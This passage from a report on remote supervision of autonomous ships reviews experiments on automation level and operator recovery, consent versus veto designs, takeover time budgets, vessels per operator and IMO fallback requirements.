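For a student who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts, one extra point of workload would lower the figure to about 70%. Students who were more tired than the rest of the sample also resolved fewer. In the group with the lower degree of automation, an extra point of workload also added 5.76 seconds to response time. Engagement did not predict performance when the two groups were combined, though the more engaged students in the higher-degree group recovered faster. Griffiths and colleagues tested whether the degree of automation changed these relationships and found no evidence that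 it did, although the two right-hand columns look different.

The result for trust conflicts with the team's earlier work. In 2022, they tested 102 students with the same higher degree of automation and found that people recovered more slowly after their trust had risen. Among those who already trusted the software more than most, each extra point of trust added 9.79 seconds to recovery. In 2025, rising trust did not slow recovery in the matching condition, and across the two groups combined it was followed by better recovery. An earlier finding that mild fatigue sped up some people's responses also did not replicate.

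Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may have meant students were getting better at predicting the software. That is possible, but the misses seem to have had no visible cause, so students could learn little except how often they happened. The 2025 students were also more tired and reported a higher workload than the earlier group, and each student faced only six misses. Until someone settles the question, a remote operations centre should not treat a supervisor's growing trust as either a warning or a reassurance. The evidence on workload is somewhat better, although the 2022 experiment found that workload had no effect.

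### Licensed crews in a plant simulator

Most of this evidence comes from students who have just learned a simplified task. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off on experts. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at dealing with failures. Their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict.

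Jamieson and Skraaning already had doubts in 2018, when *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* presented four studies "on the road to disillusionment". Elsewhere they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks cannot predict how people will perform in a control room.

Wickens and colleagues raise five objections to the plant experiment. The most serious is that the automation, a computer system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system, kept working. The "failure" was a valve that would not close. It is hardly surprising that a working aid did not make crews worse at handling a broken valve, and it may even have helped them.

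They also object that the experiment measured situation awareness by asking crews how important various readings were. A person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance during failures. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. The crews did report more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight.

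The objection about sample size is weaker than the others. A small sample can explain why an experiment found no effect on workload, but not why situation awareness went up. To dismiss the increase, a critic has to reject the measure of situation awareness. *The Harder They Fall* (2020), by Jamieson and Skraaning, answers the five points and still warns designers that evidence for the trade-off is lacking in complex work.

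Both sides have a point, partly because they are discussing different failures. The laboratory experiments show that when automation fails, people recover less well if it had been doing more of their job. The plant experiment shows that more automation need not hurt an expert crew's performance when something else breaks and the automation keeps working. Neither shows how an expert crew copes when highly automated equipment stops or starts producing wrong output. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few real operators and call the question open.

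### From the laboratory to the sea

A vessel can suffer both kinds of failure. If its engine stops while the navigation software keeps working, the plant experiment is the closer comparison, and there is little reason to think less automation would help the supervisor. If the software fails to detect a fishing boat, the air traffic experiment is closer. The supervisor, like the students, has to notice from movements on a screen that two tracks will meet and that the automation has not responded.

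The 12 seconds will not carry over to ships, even if the direction of the effect does. A vessel making ten knots travels about 62 metres in that time. That distance hardly matters when the other ship is four nautical miles from the crossing point, but it could determine whether the vessel hits a small boat close ahead. The students could resolve a conflict by selecting two aircraft, which moved apart at once. A ship takes time to respond to its rudder, and its supervisor may have to choose between several turns and check each for shallow water.

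Failures were also far more common in the simulator than anyone would accept on a working ship. The students met one about every 15 minutes, which gave them good reason to keep looking, whereas a supervisor might go weeks without seeing one. Bainbridge's argument about attention suggests that this supervisor would do worse than the students, but professional training and a better knowledge of ships should help. No experiment here shows whether the rarity of failures or the supervisor's expertise matters more.

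### Asking first or telling afterwards

The experiments so far compare automation that acts with automation that doesn't. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, looked more closely at the person's right to approve. Each of their 41 participants, about half of whom had never flown a drone, supervised four simulated drones searching for soldiers along possible routes for a supply convoy. The drones flew themselves and photographed what they found. Each participant completed four five-minute missions, one with each of these arrangements:

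- **Manual:** the participant labelled every photograph as friendly, enemy or neutral.
- **Advice:** the software suggested a label, and the participant entered one.
- **Consent:** the software filled in the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **"Veto":** the software filed the label itself, and the participant could look at it afterwards and change it.

Unlike the veto mode described earlier, the last arrangement has no countdown before the software acts. It is closer to full delegation, with people able to correct mistakes afterwards, which is suitable for labels but not for turning a ship.

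The software missed two soldiers in each mission. It also mislabelled two of those it found, except in the manual arrangement. Participants knew it would be wrong about one time in ten.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | "Veto" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
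| Participants who chose an unsafe route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Advice brought almost no benefit over manual work, presumably because people still had to study each photograph and enter the answer. Consent and "veto" both improved accuracy and reduced workload and distress, and the differences between them were too small to be meaningful.

The arrangements did differ in the mistakes that people caught. Participants left more wrong labels uncorrected as the software gained authority, and the most when it filed labels by itself. Under that arrangement, they also found fewer of the soldiers the software had missed, even compared with the manual one. Rebensky and colleagues therefore favour consent, which they say lightens the work while keeping people involved. One participant said of the "veto" arrangement, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing."

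The case for consent is reasonable, but the evidence is limited. Each mission had only two wrong labels, and there were too few unsafe routes to rank the arrangements. The five-minute missions also make consent look better because nobody has time to tire of confirming labels. Over an eight-hour watch, the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe could make consent work much like "veto", but with more clicks. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the person doesn't answer, which is the main practical difference between consent and a true veto.

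### Changing the division of work during the job

The division of work between the person and the system can change during a watch. The system makes the change in adaptive automation, and the person makes it in adaptable automation. If three ships appear at once and the supervisor stops answering prompts, an adaptive system might switch the vessel from acting only with the supervisor's consent to acting unless the supervisor vetoes. An adaptable system would wait for the supervisor to make that switch.

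Adaptive automation is meant to help people only when they need it, so that they stay practised and informed the rest of the time. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes a mechanism that moves work to the machine when the person is becoming overloaded. This requires that the machine can do the work and that the person is willing to hand it over.

The system also needs a trigger, and Griffiths and colleagues discuss several. Falling performance, such as missed prompts, is easy to measure, but by then the person is already in difficulty. Heart rate or eye movements might give earlier warning, but they are not reliable signs of mental state. People can rate their own workload, but doing so interrupts them. Outside events, such as fog or the approach to a port, are the easiest triggers to predict and test, but they don't measure the state of the person on watch.

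Even when a trigger correctly detects that the supervisor is overloaded, the designer must still decide whether the software should then get more authority or less. More authority reduces the supervisor's load but may slow their recovery if the software then fails, while less authority keeps them better informed but adds work when they are already overloaded. In the air traffic experiment, poorer recovery followed high workload, which favours taking work away from a busy person. But it may be better to start with tasks such as routine messages or paperwork than with navigation. The states that predicted recovery changed between the 2022 and 2025 experiments, so Griffiths and colleagues call for more research into which ones a system could rely on.

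Changes in automation that the person did not ask for carry risks. Bainbridge cites research showing that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, or they and the computer will run into the same trouble as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. People also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. A system with a single workload threshold could switch back and forth as the workload hovers around it. Engineers can prevent this by setting two thresholds. For example, the software could take over a task when four prompts are waiting and hand it back only when none are.

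Adaptable automation avoids most of these surprises because the person who made the change knows about it. But choosing takes attention, which is scarcest when help would be most useful. People also may not choose as a designer would hope. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer assign most of the work when things were quiet, and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

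As a compromise, the system can propose the switch and the person can accept it. The designer then has to decide whether the switch goes ahead if nobody answers, which is again the choice between consent and veto. For the vessel, a sensible design would tie most changes to places and conditions the supervisor knows in advance, and let the supervisor reduce the software's authority at any time. An automatic increase in that authority needs a stronger case and a message the supervisor cannot easily miss.

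### Choosing consent, veto or full delegation

How far automation should go depends on how reliable the software is, how easily people can reverse its actions and how much time they have. A designer can consider these factors separately for each function.

**1. Does a person have time to respond?** An operator needs time to notice the prompt, understand the situation, decide and send a command over the link. If the action must begin sooner than that, the designer has to delegate it to the system and set its limits beforehand. Bainbridge's rule for plants is that nobody should build one if a failure would need a response within seconds, would have no reliable automatic response and would have unacceptable consequences. The equivalent for a vessel is to stay out of waters where it might need such a response.

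**2. Decide what should happen if nobody answers.** If people respond equally well to both kinds of prompt, only the unanswered ones matter, and consent is better if:

p × cost of a wrong action > (1 − p) × cost of not acting when action is needed

Here p is the probability that the software's proposal is wrong. If the software is wrong about 2% of turns in open water, veto is better unless a wrong turn is more than 49 times as harmful as failing to make a necessary one. If the sonar aid is wrong about one new ship in three, consent is better when a wrong report is more than twice as harmful as a late one. This is usually the case, because most reports can wait. Reversibility also matters, because a mistake that someone can quickly undo does little harm.

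**3. A designer should check whether the person improves the result.** People stop some good actions as well as bad ones. Suppose a system proposed 1,000 turns, 20 of them wrong, and a supervisor rejected turns at the rates that Smith and colleagues found among sonar searchers. The supervisor would stop 15 wrong turns and 196 right ones. A veto would then be worthwhile only if carrying out a wrong turn were at least 13 times as bad as stopping a right one. If 100 of the 1,000 turns were wrong, it would need to be only 2.4 times as bad. Supervising ships is a different task from searching sonar, so a designer should measure these rates with the actual supervisors. Stopping a right turn also does much less harm with 20 minutes left, when the supervisor can still order another, than with two.

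**4. Software can handle decisions that people can safely correct later.** If an error is easy to reverse and the software has a good record in the same conditions, asking the supervisor about every case wastes attention needed elsewhere. The software should still log what it did, and someone should check a random sample, including cases where it decided to do nothing.

**5. Manual practice.** People lose practice at the functions they delegate. The owner should schedule regular manual work or simulator sessions for every function that a person may have to take over, and include these in the cost of the automation.

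Applied to the two examples, the procedure gives something like this:

| Function | Reliability | Can people reverse it? | Time to answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a faint contact | Low | Yes, until the operator reports it | Minutes | Consent |
| Label a loud merchant ship | Good, if local tests confirm it | Yes | Minutes | Delegation, with sample checks |
| Discard a contact as background noise | Unknown until someone counts the lost ships | Only if the software keeps the recording | None, since the operator never sees it | Delegation only with recordings kept and sampled |
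| Turn for a crossing ship 24 minutes away | High in open water | Partly, while there is room | Minutes | Veto |
| Swerve for a boat close ahead | Hard to establish | No | Seconds | Delegation within preset limits |
| Enter a harbour after waiting outside | Depends on traffic and weather | Not easily | As long as it is safe to wait | Consent |

The harbour entry and the crossing turn both carry a risk of collision, but they call for different levels of automation because a vessel can often wait safely outside a harbour until an operator consents. If a rising gale made the anchorage unsafe, waiting for consent would no longer be safe, and the designer would need another plan for when the operator doesn't respond.

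The table also assumes that the supervisor faces only one prompt at a time. Two sixty-second countdowns that start together leave about thirty seconds for each, so a veto that works well for one vessel may give little protection when the same person is supervising several.

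## Supervising navigation: time to take over and number of vessels

A supervisor ashore has more time to stop a bad turn, or to order one that the software has missed, when the vessel's sensors detect the other ship from farther away and the two are closing more slowly. How quickly the supervisor can respond depends largely on what they were doing when the alert came, and someone watching six vessels was probably looking at a different one.

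### How the vessel avoids a collision

Radar usually detects a large ship many miles away, but it can lose a small wooden or plastic boat among the echoes from waves. Cameras help show what the radar has found when visibility is good. AIS adds the course and speed of any ship that is broadcasting. The software must work out which echoes, images and AIS reports belong to the same ship.

A single echo gives a distance and a bearing but no course or speed. The software gets those by tracking the echo over many turns of the radar antenna, so its first estimates are rough and improve over the next few minutes. From the track it predicts the closest point of approach, where the two ships will be nearest to each other if neither changes course or speed. Let r be the other ship's position relative to the vessel, and v its velocity relative to the vessel:

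time to closest point = −(r · v) / (v · v)

distance at closest point = |r + v × time to closest point|

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their eastward parts plus the product of their northward parts. In the crossing example, the other ship is four nautical miles east and four north of the vessel, so r is (4, 4). It heads west at ten knots while the vessel heads north at ten, so v is (−10, −10). The time is 80/200 of an hour, or 24 minutes, and the distance is zero, so the ships would collide. A negative time would mean the ships had already passed their closest point.

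Software typically treats an encounter as risky when the time to closest approach and the distance at that point both fall below set limits, such as half an hour and one mile. The distance limit has to leave room for tracking errors. In this example, if the software had the other ship's course wrong by five degrees, it would predict that the ships would pass a quarter of a mile apart instead of colliding.

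Next, the software works out which collision regulation applies. In this example, the crossing rule requires the uncrewed vessel to give way. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it is passing. When only one ship has to give way, the other must hold its course and speed, though it may act if the first is plainly failing to give way. When ships cannot see each other in fog, both must take avoiding action if they are getting too close. Some duties, such as acting "in ample time" and with regard for good seamanship, are hard to program because they call for judgement.

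Finally, the software compares possible changes of course and speed by recalculating the closest point of approach to every ship nearby. IMO expects the decision to be timely, to respect the ship's safe operating limits and to follow from an assessment of the risk. The longer a supervisor takes to decide, the less distance a given turn leaves between the ships. If the vessel turns 40 degrees to starboard with 24 minutes left, it passes 1.9 miles from the other ship. The same turn gives about one mile with 12 minutes left and half a mile with six, even before allowing for the time the vessel takes to turn.

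### What the supervisor sees from shore

Screens in a remote operations centre can show a chart with the vessel's route and the ships it is tracking, the radar and camera pictures, and the software's planned turn. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a prototype from the Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that puts the camera view first and explicitly shows which mode the vessel is in and who has control.

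Without trying, officers on a bridge feel the ship roll, hear the engine labour and catch sight of a fishing boat through a side window. Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, calls the resulting awareness "ship sense" and points out that a remote operator has to get everything from a screen. Remote operators therefore depend more on their equipment when they make decisions, as Lynch (2025) notes in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*. If the tracking software misses a boat, the chart shows open water, and only the radar or camera picture can reveal the mistake.

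Arholm describes a study that interviewed six bridge officers and identified 165 pieces of information that an operator ashore would need. Putting all of them on the screen could overwhelm the operator, so showing more data is not an easy remedy.

Copying a ship's bridge has not worked well either. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes a supervision station built on top of a complete bridge system, which six people used to supervise simulated uncrewed cargo ships. The limits of human perception caused problems even though the system was made of parts that people assume to be reliable. Bridge instruments supplement the view from the window, so they are probably a poor replacement for it.

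### A time budget for taking over

A supervisor can take over in time only if:

time available > alerting + regaining situation awareness + deciding + link delay

Alerting runs from the moment the sensors detect the other ship until the supervisor notices the alert. Link delay covers both the picture's trip to shore and the command's trip back. The time available is:

(distance at detection − distance by which the vessel must act) / closing speed

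The second distance must be long enough for the vessel to complete its turn, so a loaded ship that responds slowly to its rudder must start turning further out.

Suppose a vessel's sensors detect a ship 4 nautical miles away, the gap is closing at 30 knots, and the vessel must act before the gap falls to 1.5 miles. Closing those 2.5 miles takes 300 seconds. If the sensors instead detect a small boat only 1 mile away, closing at 20 knots, and the vessel must act before the gap falls to half a mile, there are only 90 seconds. The second gap closes more slowly, but there is less time because the sensors detect the boat so late.

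The most relevant figures on how long people need to take over come from a survey of captains. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. From the captain's point of view, the ship has been running itself until then, so the call resembles a request for help from an autonomous vessel. The captains said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Nine said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest answer was ten. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

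The captains recalled these times from memory, and the times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console doesn't have to make. For people already in the control room, Wróbel and colleagues cite studies that suggest a takeover takes around 20 seconds or more. But the captains had the advantage of an officer who could tell them what was happening. In their most stressful call, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages. An uncrewed vessel has no officer on board, so its supervisor has to start from the alarms.

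The captains usually had more time as well. They recalled having 8.1 minutes to avert the danger in their most stressful call and 10.3 in their most recent one, so they still had at least five minutes once they were ready. In the two cases above, the total time available is five minutes or less.

The table applies the budget to three supervisors. Only the 20-second and 174-second (2.9-minute) figures come from research. The other figures are assumptions, which a designer would replace with measurements from the actual centre.

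| Seconds needed | Watching this vessel | At the console, busy with another vessel | On call, away from the console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Regaining situation awareness | 20 | 60 | 174, with the walk |
| Deciding | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Link delay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **50** | **110** | **224** |
| Ship at 4 miles (300 available) | 250 to spare | 190 to spare | 76 to spare |
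| Boat at 1 mile (90 available) | 40 to spare | 20 too late | 134 too late |

All three supervisors can deal with the ship, but a captain who needs five minutes to get ready would be too late. Only the supervisor already watching this vessel can deal with the boat.

A centre has to decide which kind of supervisor to employ. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes a backup operator, who follows the navigation and judges whether to take over, from one who stays on standby until the system signals that it needs help. The review covers 100 studies and finds that operators' unsafe actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. Standby operators alone are not enough where small boats appear at close range.

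### When a veto is only nominal

A veto is useful only if the supervisor has time to use it before the countdown ends. With a 60-second countdown, a supervisor who is already watching the vessel needs 50 seconds and has just enough time. A supervisor who is busy elsewhere needs 110 seconds, so the vessel starts to turn before they understand why.

This supervisor has a veto in name only, even for the large ship, although the encounter itself allows 300 seconds. The designer can fix that by lengthening the countdown to three minutes, but the ship would then turn later and pass at a smaller distance. No countdown can fix it for the small boat, because the encounter allows less than the 110 seconds needed.

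A countdown only slightly longer than the average response time is also too short. If the attentive supervisor's response times are normally distributed with a mean of 50 seconds and a standard deviation of 15, about one in four will exceed the sixty-second limit. To allow enough time for 19 out of 20 responses, the countdown would have to last about 75 seconds. Designers should therefore time many responses and base the countdown on the slow ones.

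IMO gives no figure for the "ample time" that operators should have, so the owner must set one and justify it. IMO also expects any means of overriding the navigation system to be simple to operate, independent of that system and able to give control immediately. Such an override helps a supervisor who is a few seconds late, but it helps less when the vessel is halfway through a turn close to another ship, since reversing the turn may be more dangerous than finishing it.

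The whole budget assumes that an alert comes. If none comes and the supervisor doesn't recognise the failure, the alerting time has no upper limit. Arholm cites a small maritime experiment with 12 participants in which the automation failed and no alarm sounded. All but one of the participants without specific training failed to recognise the failure.

Designers have a few ways to gain time. Better sensors detect small boats further out. The software can also alert the supervisor sooner, but its early predictions are less certain, so there will be more false alarms. *Foundation models on the bridge* recommends a third option, in which the vessel takes a safe action by itself to give a person time to catch up. For example, suppose the vessel contributes 15 of the 30 knots of closing speed in the first case and slows to five. The closing speed drops to 20 knots, and the 300 seconds become 450,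 ignoring the time it takes to slow down. The vessel can't do this in every encounter, because slowing may confuse the other ship when the vessel should be holding its course and speed.

### Experiments with remote supervisors

Time pressure and the number of vessels both matter in the simulator. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people, some of them navigators and the others gamers. The experiment varied four more conditions:

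- whether the participant supervised one vessel or three;
- whether a critical event left 20 or 60 seconds to respond;
- whether a decision support system was available;
- whether the participant had been watching passively for 5 or 30 minutes beforehand.

Each participant dealt with two events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem and take control.

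Participants performed worse with three vessels than with one, worse with 20 seconds to take over than with 60, and worse without decision support. The longer wait affected their boredom but had only a minor effect on their performance. The navigators did no better or worse than the gamers.

At a closing speed of 20 knots, the gap shrinks by about 620 metres in 60 seconds and about 210 in 20 seconds, so these results apply to the small boat and not to the ship at four miles. They are still the best evidence here that extra vessels make a supervisor worse at handling an emergency on one of them. The experiment had five conditions with two settings each, which makes 32 combinations, and only 32 participants. It is therefore not a strong test of how the conditions combine, such as whether decision support can make up for two extra vessels, which an owner would want to know when deciding how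 to staff a centre. Half an hour is also a short wait compared with a watch of several hours, so the results don't establish that boredom is harmless.

Arholm tested more vessels with fewer people. Thirteen men, aged 21 to 72, supervised one, three or six simulated vessels from the first version of a control centre at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. They went through four scenarios. The first was the same for everyone and was meant to build trust in the automation, and the other three each contained a deliberate incident. Participants with three or six vessels felt less aware of the situation than those with one, and reported a higher workload.

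Arholm concludes that this interface did not support awareness of more than one vessel. With only four or five people in each group, the result applies to one early design and does not show a limit on what people can do. Perceived awareness is also an imperfect measure, because a supervisor who has missed a ship may still feel well informed.

Lynch's thesis examines likely errors but does not time takeovers. It combines interviews with a method that breaks an uncrewed survey mission into small tasks and identifies the mistakes that the control centre's design might cause in each. It also analyses a crash of an uncrewed aircraft, comparing what happened during the landing attempt with what was supposed to happen. Designers can use such methods before the centre is built, when displays are still easy to change. The methods identify possible mistakes, but designers still need timed trials to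 measure how often those mistakes happen and how many seconds recovery takes.

### How many vessels one person can supervise

In research on controlling several robots, fan-out is the number of machines one person can manage. Researchers estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person must attend to it before leaving it alone again.

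fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a vessel can run for 20 minutes between checks (its neglect time) and each check takes 4 minutes, one supervisor has time to check 20/4 + 1 = 6 vessels: the first, and five others while it runs alone. If fog cuts the neglect time to 4 minutes, the number falls to 2.

A European research project called MUNIN also suggested six ships per operator. Under its scheme, the operator would spend five minutes actively monitoring each ship in turn, then 30 minutes passively monitoring all six. That leaves up to 55 minutes between close looks at any one ship. Arholm points out that the project's report does not explain how the scheme was developed or tested, and marks the results as inconclusive. Six was therefore a planning assumption, and getting the same number from a formula with round numbers does not make it better supported.

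Interaction time depends on what the supervisor does. Besides monitoring, *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) lists three kinds of control. In strategic control, the operator gives instructions to the entire fleet. Tactical control concerns one ship over a shorter period, and in direct control the operator operates the ship's functions personally. Instructing the whole fleet takes little time per vessel, but steering one vessel into a berth takes the operator's full attention, so the vessel's neglect time is zero and fan-out is 1.

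Neglect time is probably longest in the middle of an ocean. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, considers it likely that one operator will oversee several ships on long open-ocean transits. That prediction is reasonable, but it means a centre has to change its staffing as its ships approach the coast.

### When two vessels need help at once

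At a fan-out of 6, vessels that each need 4 minutes of attention in every 24 take up all of the supervisor's time. This works only if each vessel needs attention just as the supervisor finishes with the one before, and real vessels do not follow such a regular schedule. If each vessel needs attention a sixth of the time, at random, then when one needs attention there is a 60% chance that at least one of the other five does too. The chance is 31% with three vessels and 17% with two.

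Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the formula in 2008, in work on uncrewed aircraft, by adding the time that vehicles spend waiting for their operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle waits when the operator is dealing with another vehicle, is getting reoriented after switching between them, or has not realised that the vehicle needs help. Suppose these delays add two, one and two minutes to the vessel's 4-minute check, for a total of nine. Fan-out is then 20/9 + 1, or about 3.2, so the supervisor can manage three vessels instead of six.

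In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by up to 67%. Waits that arose because operators had not realised an aircraft needed them contributed most. The prediction still fell by 36% when the aircraft acted by themselves unless the operator intervened, which is close to veto mode. Giving the software more authority shortens the queue, but it does little to help a supervisor who hasn't noticed the problem.

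Waiting times are still averages, so they don't show whether a supervisor can prevent a collision in a particular encounter. Suppose two of the supervisor's vessels each detect a ship at four miles in the same minute, with 300 seconds available for each. If the supervisor spends the usual 4 minutes on the first, 60 seconds remain for the second. A supervisor who has been busy with another vessel needs 110 seconds, so the second vessel gets no effective supervision, even if the day's average workload looks comfortable.

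Such coincidences are more common than chance alone would produce, because the same fog, gale or rush-hour ferry traffic affects every vessel in the area. If fog reaches all six vessels, fan-out drops from 6 to 2 and someone else has to take over four of them, while colleagues with vessels in the same fog are also trying to hand some over. Owners can reduce this risk by giving each supervisor vessels in different waters, but the supervisor then has to keep several unrelated traffic situations in mind, which probably makes each switch slower.

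A centre might also move vessels between supervisors before anyone became overloaded, if it could detect the rising workload in time. Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, had five aerospace students control several simulated drones during a 30-minute wildfire search that grew steadily harder. A combined measure of brain activity and eye movements had an average correlation of 0.73 with an index of task performance calculated from the mission. That is a good result for such measurements, but it accounts for only about half of the variation in the index, and the sample was small. A centre should probably start by counting the alerts waiting for each supervisor, which it can already do without physiological sensors.

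*Foundation models on the bridge* reports that, as of December 2025, there was no known published demonstration of one operator supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. The cautious course is therefore to start with one vessel per supervisor and add a second only after tests in which both vessels need help at once.

### What IMO expects of centres with several ships

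IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator. It expects each centre to justify its arrangements ship by ship, with a separate certificate for each. Each ship also needs its own minimum safe manning document, which states the smallest number of qualified people who may operate it. A centre that runs several ships should have a master plan covering watchkeeping and other tasks across all of them. Every flag state (the country that registers a ship) that issued one of the manning documents has to approve the plan. Without it, two countries could each approve a document that relies on the same person to work on different ships at the same hour.

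Changing the number of vessels can reopen the approval. IMO gives the example of a centre with operators approved to control one ship. If the owner adds a second, the assumptions behind the approval may need review. The original risk assessment may have assumed a supervisor who is always watching that one vessel and needs 50 seconds to take over, and adding a second vessel can raise that time to 110 seconds.

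When one workstation shows alerts for several ships, IMO expects it to group them by ship and let the operator transfer the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. Abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship should count as alarms. During an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over.

This last provision has a large effect on staffing. Suppose four operators at a centre supervise six vessels each, 24 in all. An emergency on one vessel takes its operator away from the other five, leaving the remaining three operators with about eight vessels each, well over the planned six. To stay within six during an emergency, the four operators could normally supervise only about 19 vessels in total, and fewer if the emergency needs more than one person. The centre also has to give the colleagues time to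 understand the vessels they receive. IMO expects operators to have enough time to establish situation awareness before they take responsibility for a watch, and a sudden transfer mid-watch creates the same need.

### What remote operators need to know

Remote operators should be qualified to at least the level that the international convention on seafarers' training requires of people at sea. IMO also expects them to train in remote operation, demonstrate their competence and familiarise themselves with each ship the centre assigns them to. Familiarisation adds to the work of supervising several vessels. An operator with six different ships has to learn how quickly each one turns and stops, and remember which is which in an emergency, so a fleet of sister ships would be much easier to supervise.

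Veitch and colleagues found that gamers did as well as navigators, but they tested each person on two short interventions, in which reading a screen quickly matters a great deal. A supervisor also has to judge what a fishing boat is likely to do next, talk to other ships by radio and recognise when a legal manoeuvre would be unwise in the weather, so the result does not settle whether supervisors need seafaring qualifications. It does suggest that gamers could learn part of the job quickly, and that navigators' experience does not by itself prepare them for the console.

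When a centre's operators pass vessels to one another, they need teamwork as well as individual skill. Lynch has developed a set of behavioural markers, or observable signs of good teamwork, for the people and machines that operate uncrewed ships together. They include closed-loop communication, in which the receiver confirms each message, and backup behaviour, in which one team member helps another who is struggling. An assessor could use them in simulator exercises to see, for example, whether, before accepting control, the person receiving a vessel states its course, the nearest danger and the time left.

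IMO also allows flag states to count experience in a remote operations centre as equivalent to time at sea when operators renew their certificates. This is practical, since few people would accept long voyages just to keep a shore job, but it means a fully certified supervisor may not have worked aboard a ship for many years. The first remote operators will bring ship sense from earlier careers at sea. For later operators to have it, owners will need to send them to sea from time to time or find out whether it can be learned in a simulator.

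## Planning for lost links and unexpected conditions

When a vessel's communications fail, a supervisor ashore can no longer approve, veto or override anything, and the vessel has only its software and the instructions it already carries. Someone therefore has to decide before departure what it will do. IMO's MASS Code sets out a sequence of terms for this planning, from the limits of one piece of equipment to an emergency plan for the whole ship.

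### One vessel in fog

The sequence begins with the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a single system works as intended. For the uncrewed cargo vessel's cameras, the owner might set a minimum visibility of two nautical miles. IMO expects each autonomous or remotely operated system to detect whether it is within its design domain. This can be difficult. An instrument can measure fog, but a camera with salt on its lens may keep producing pictures that do not show small boats.

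The operational envelope describes the capabilities and limits of the whole vessel. It covers weather, traffic, radio coverage, the division of work between people and software, and the design domains of all the relevant systems. One of IMO's examples is a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. The envelope also allows for faults that designers can reasonably foresee, so a vessel can lose a system and still be within it.

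Suppose fog cuts visibility to half a mile, which puts the cameras outside their design domain. The radar still works, and the owner's envelope lets the vessel navigate by radar at up to six knots while a supervisor watches. The vessel slows down, alerts the supervisor and carries on. It is in a degraded state, meaning that one system has left its design domain but the ship is still within its envelope.

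Then the satellite link fails, along with a backup that turns out to share its power supply. In clear weather this might also be only a degraded state, because the owner could allow a few unsupervised hours in open water. In fog, losing both links takes the vessel outside its envelope, because it was allowed to rely on radar only while supervised. It has to enter a fallback state, defined in advance for when it cannot stay within its envelope. It might slow to three knots and circle in a patch of open water that the owner chose beforehand.

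| | Link working | No link |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear weather** | Normal operation | Degraded state: continue for up to three hours |
| **Fog** | Degraded state: six knots, with a supervisor watching | Fallback state: circle slowly in the chosen patch |

Neither problem alone would have interrupted the voyage, so an owner who tested them one at a time would never see the fallback state. Ten systems that can each degrade make 45 pairs, and some pairs are more likely to degrade together than their separate failure rates suggest. For example, heavy rain can clutter a radar picture and weaken a satellite signal at the same time. IMO expects the risk assessment to cover events that affect several systems at once.

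If the fallback state fails too, the contingency plan begins. Suppose the engine stops and the vessel drifts towards a shoal. The plan might have the vessel drop anchor and warn nearby ships by short-range radio. It might also have staff ashore call the coastguard and arrange a tug, but they don't know the engine has stopped.

IMO expects a vessel to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but the notification cannot get through if the link is lost. The centre should therefore treat a loss of contact as an alert and be able to look up what the vessel will be doing. The record that accompanies the safety certificate has a table listing what triggers each fallback state, how the vessel responds and, if there are several states, the order in which it uses them.

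IMO also expects a human master to have the means to intervene when necessary, whatever the mode of operation. A master ashore loses those means when the link is lost, so the fallback state has to take the place of intervention and be safe with nobody watching. IMO wants owners to be able to test this state and show that it creates no intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a vessel may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

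### Deciding when the link has failed

IMO expects connectivity to stay "at capacity" after any single failure. A backup link does not meet that standard if it shares the main link's power supply, or if it carries only text, which would leave the supervisor without the radar and camera pictures.

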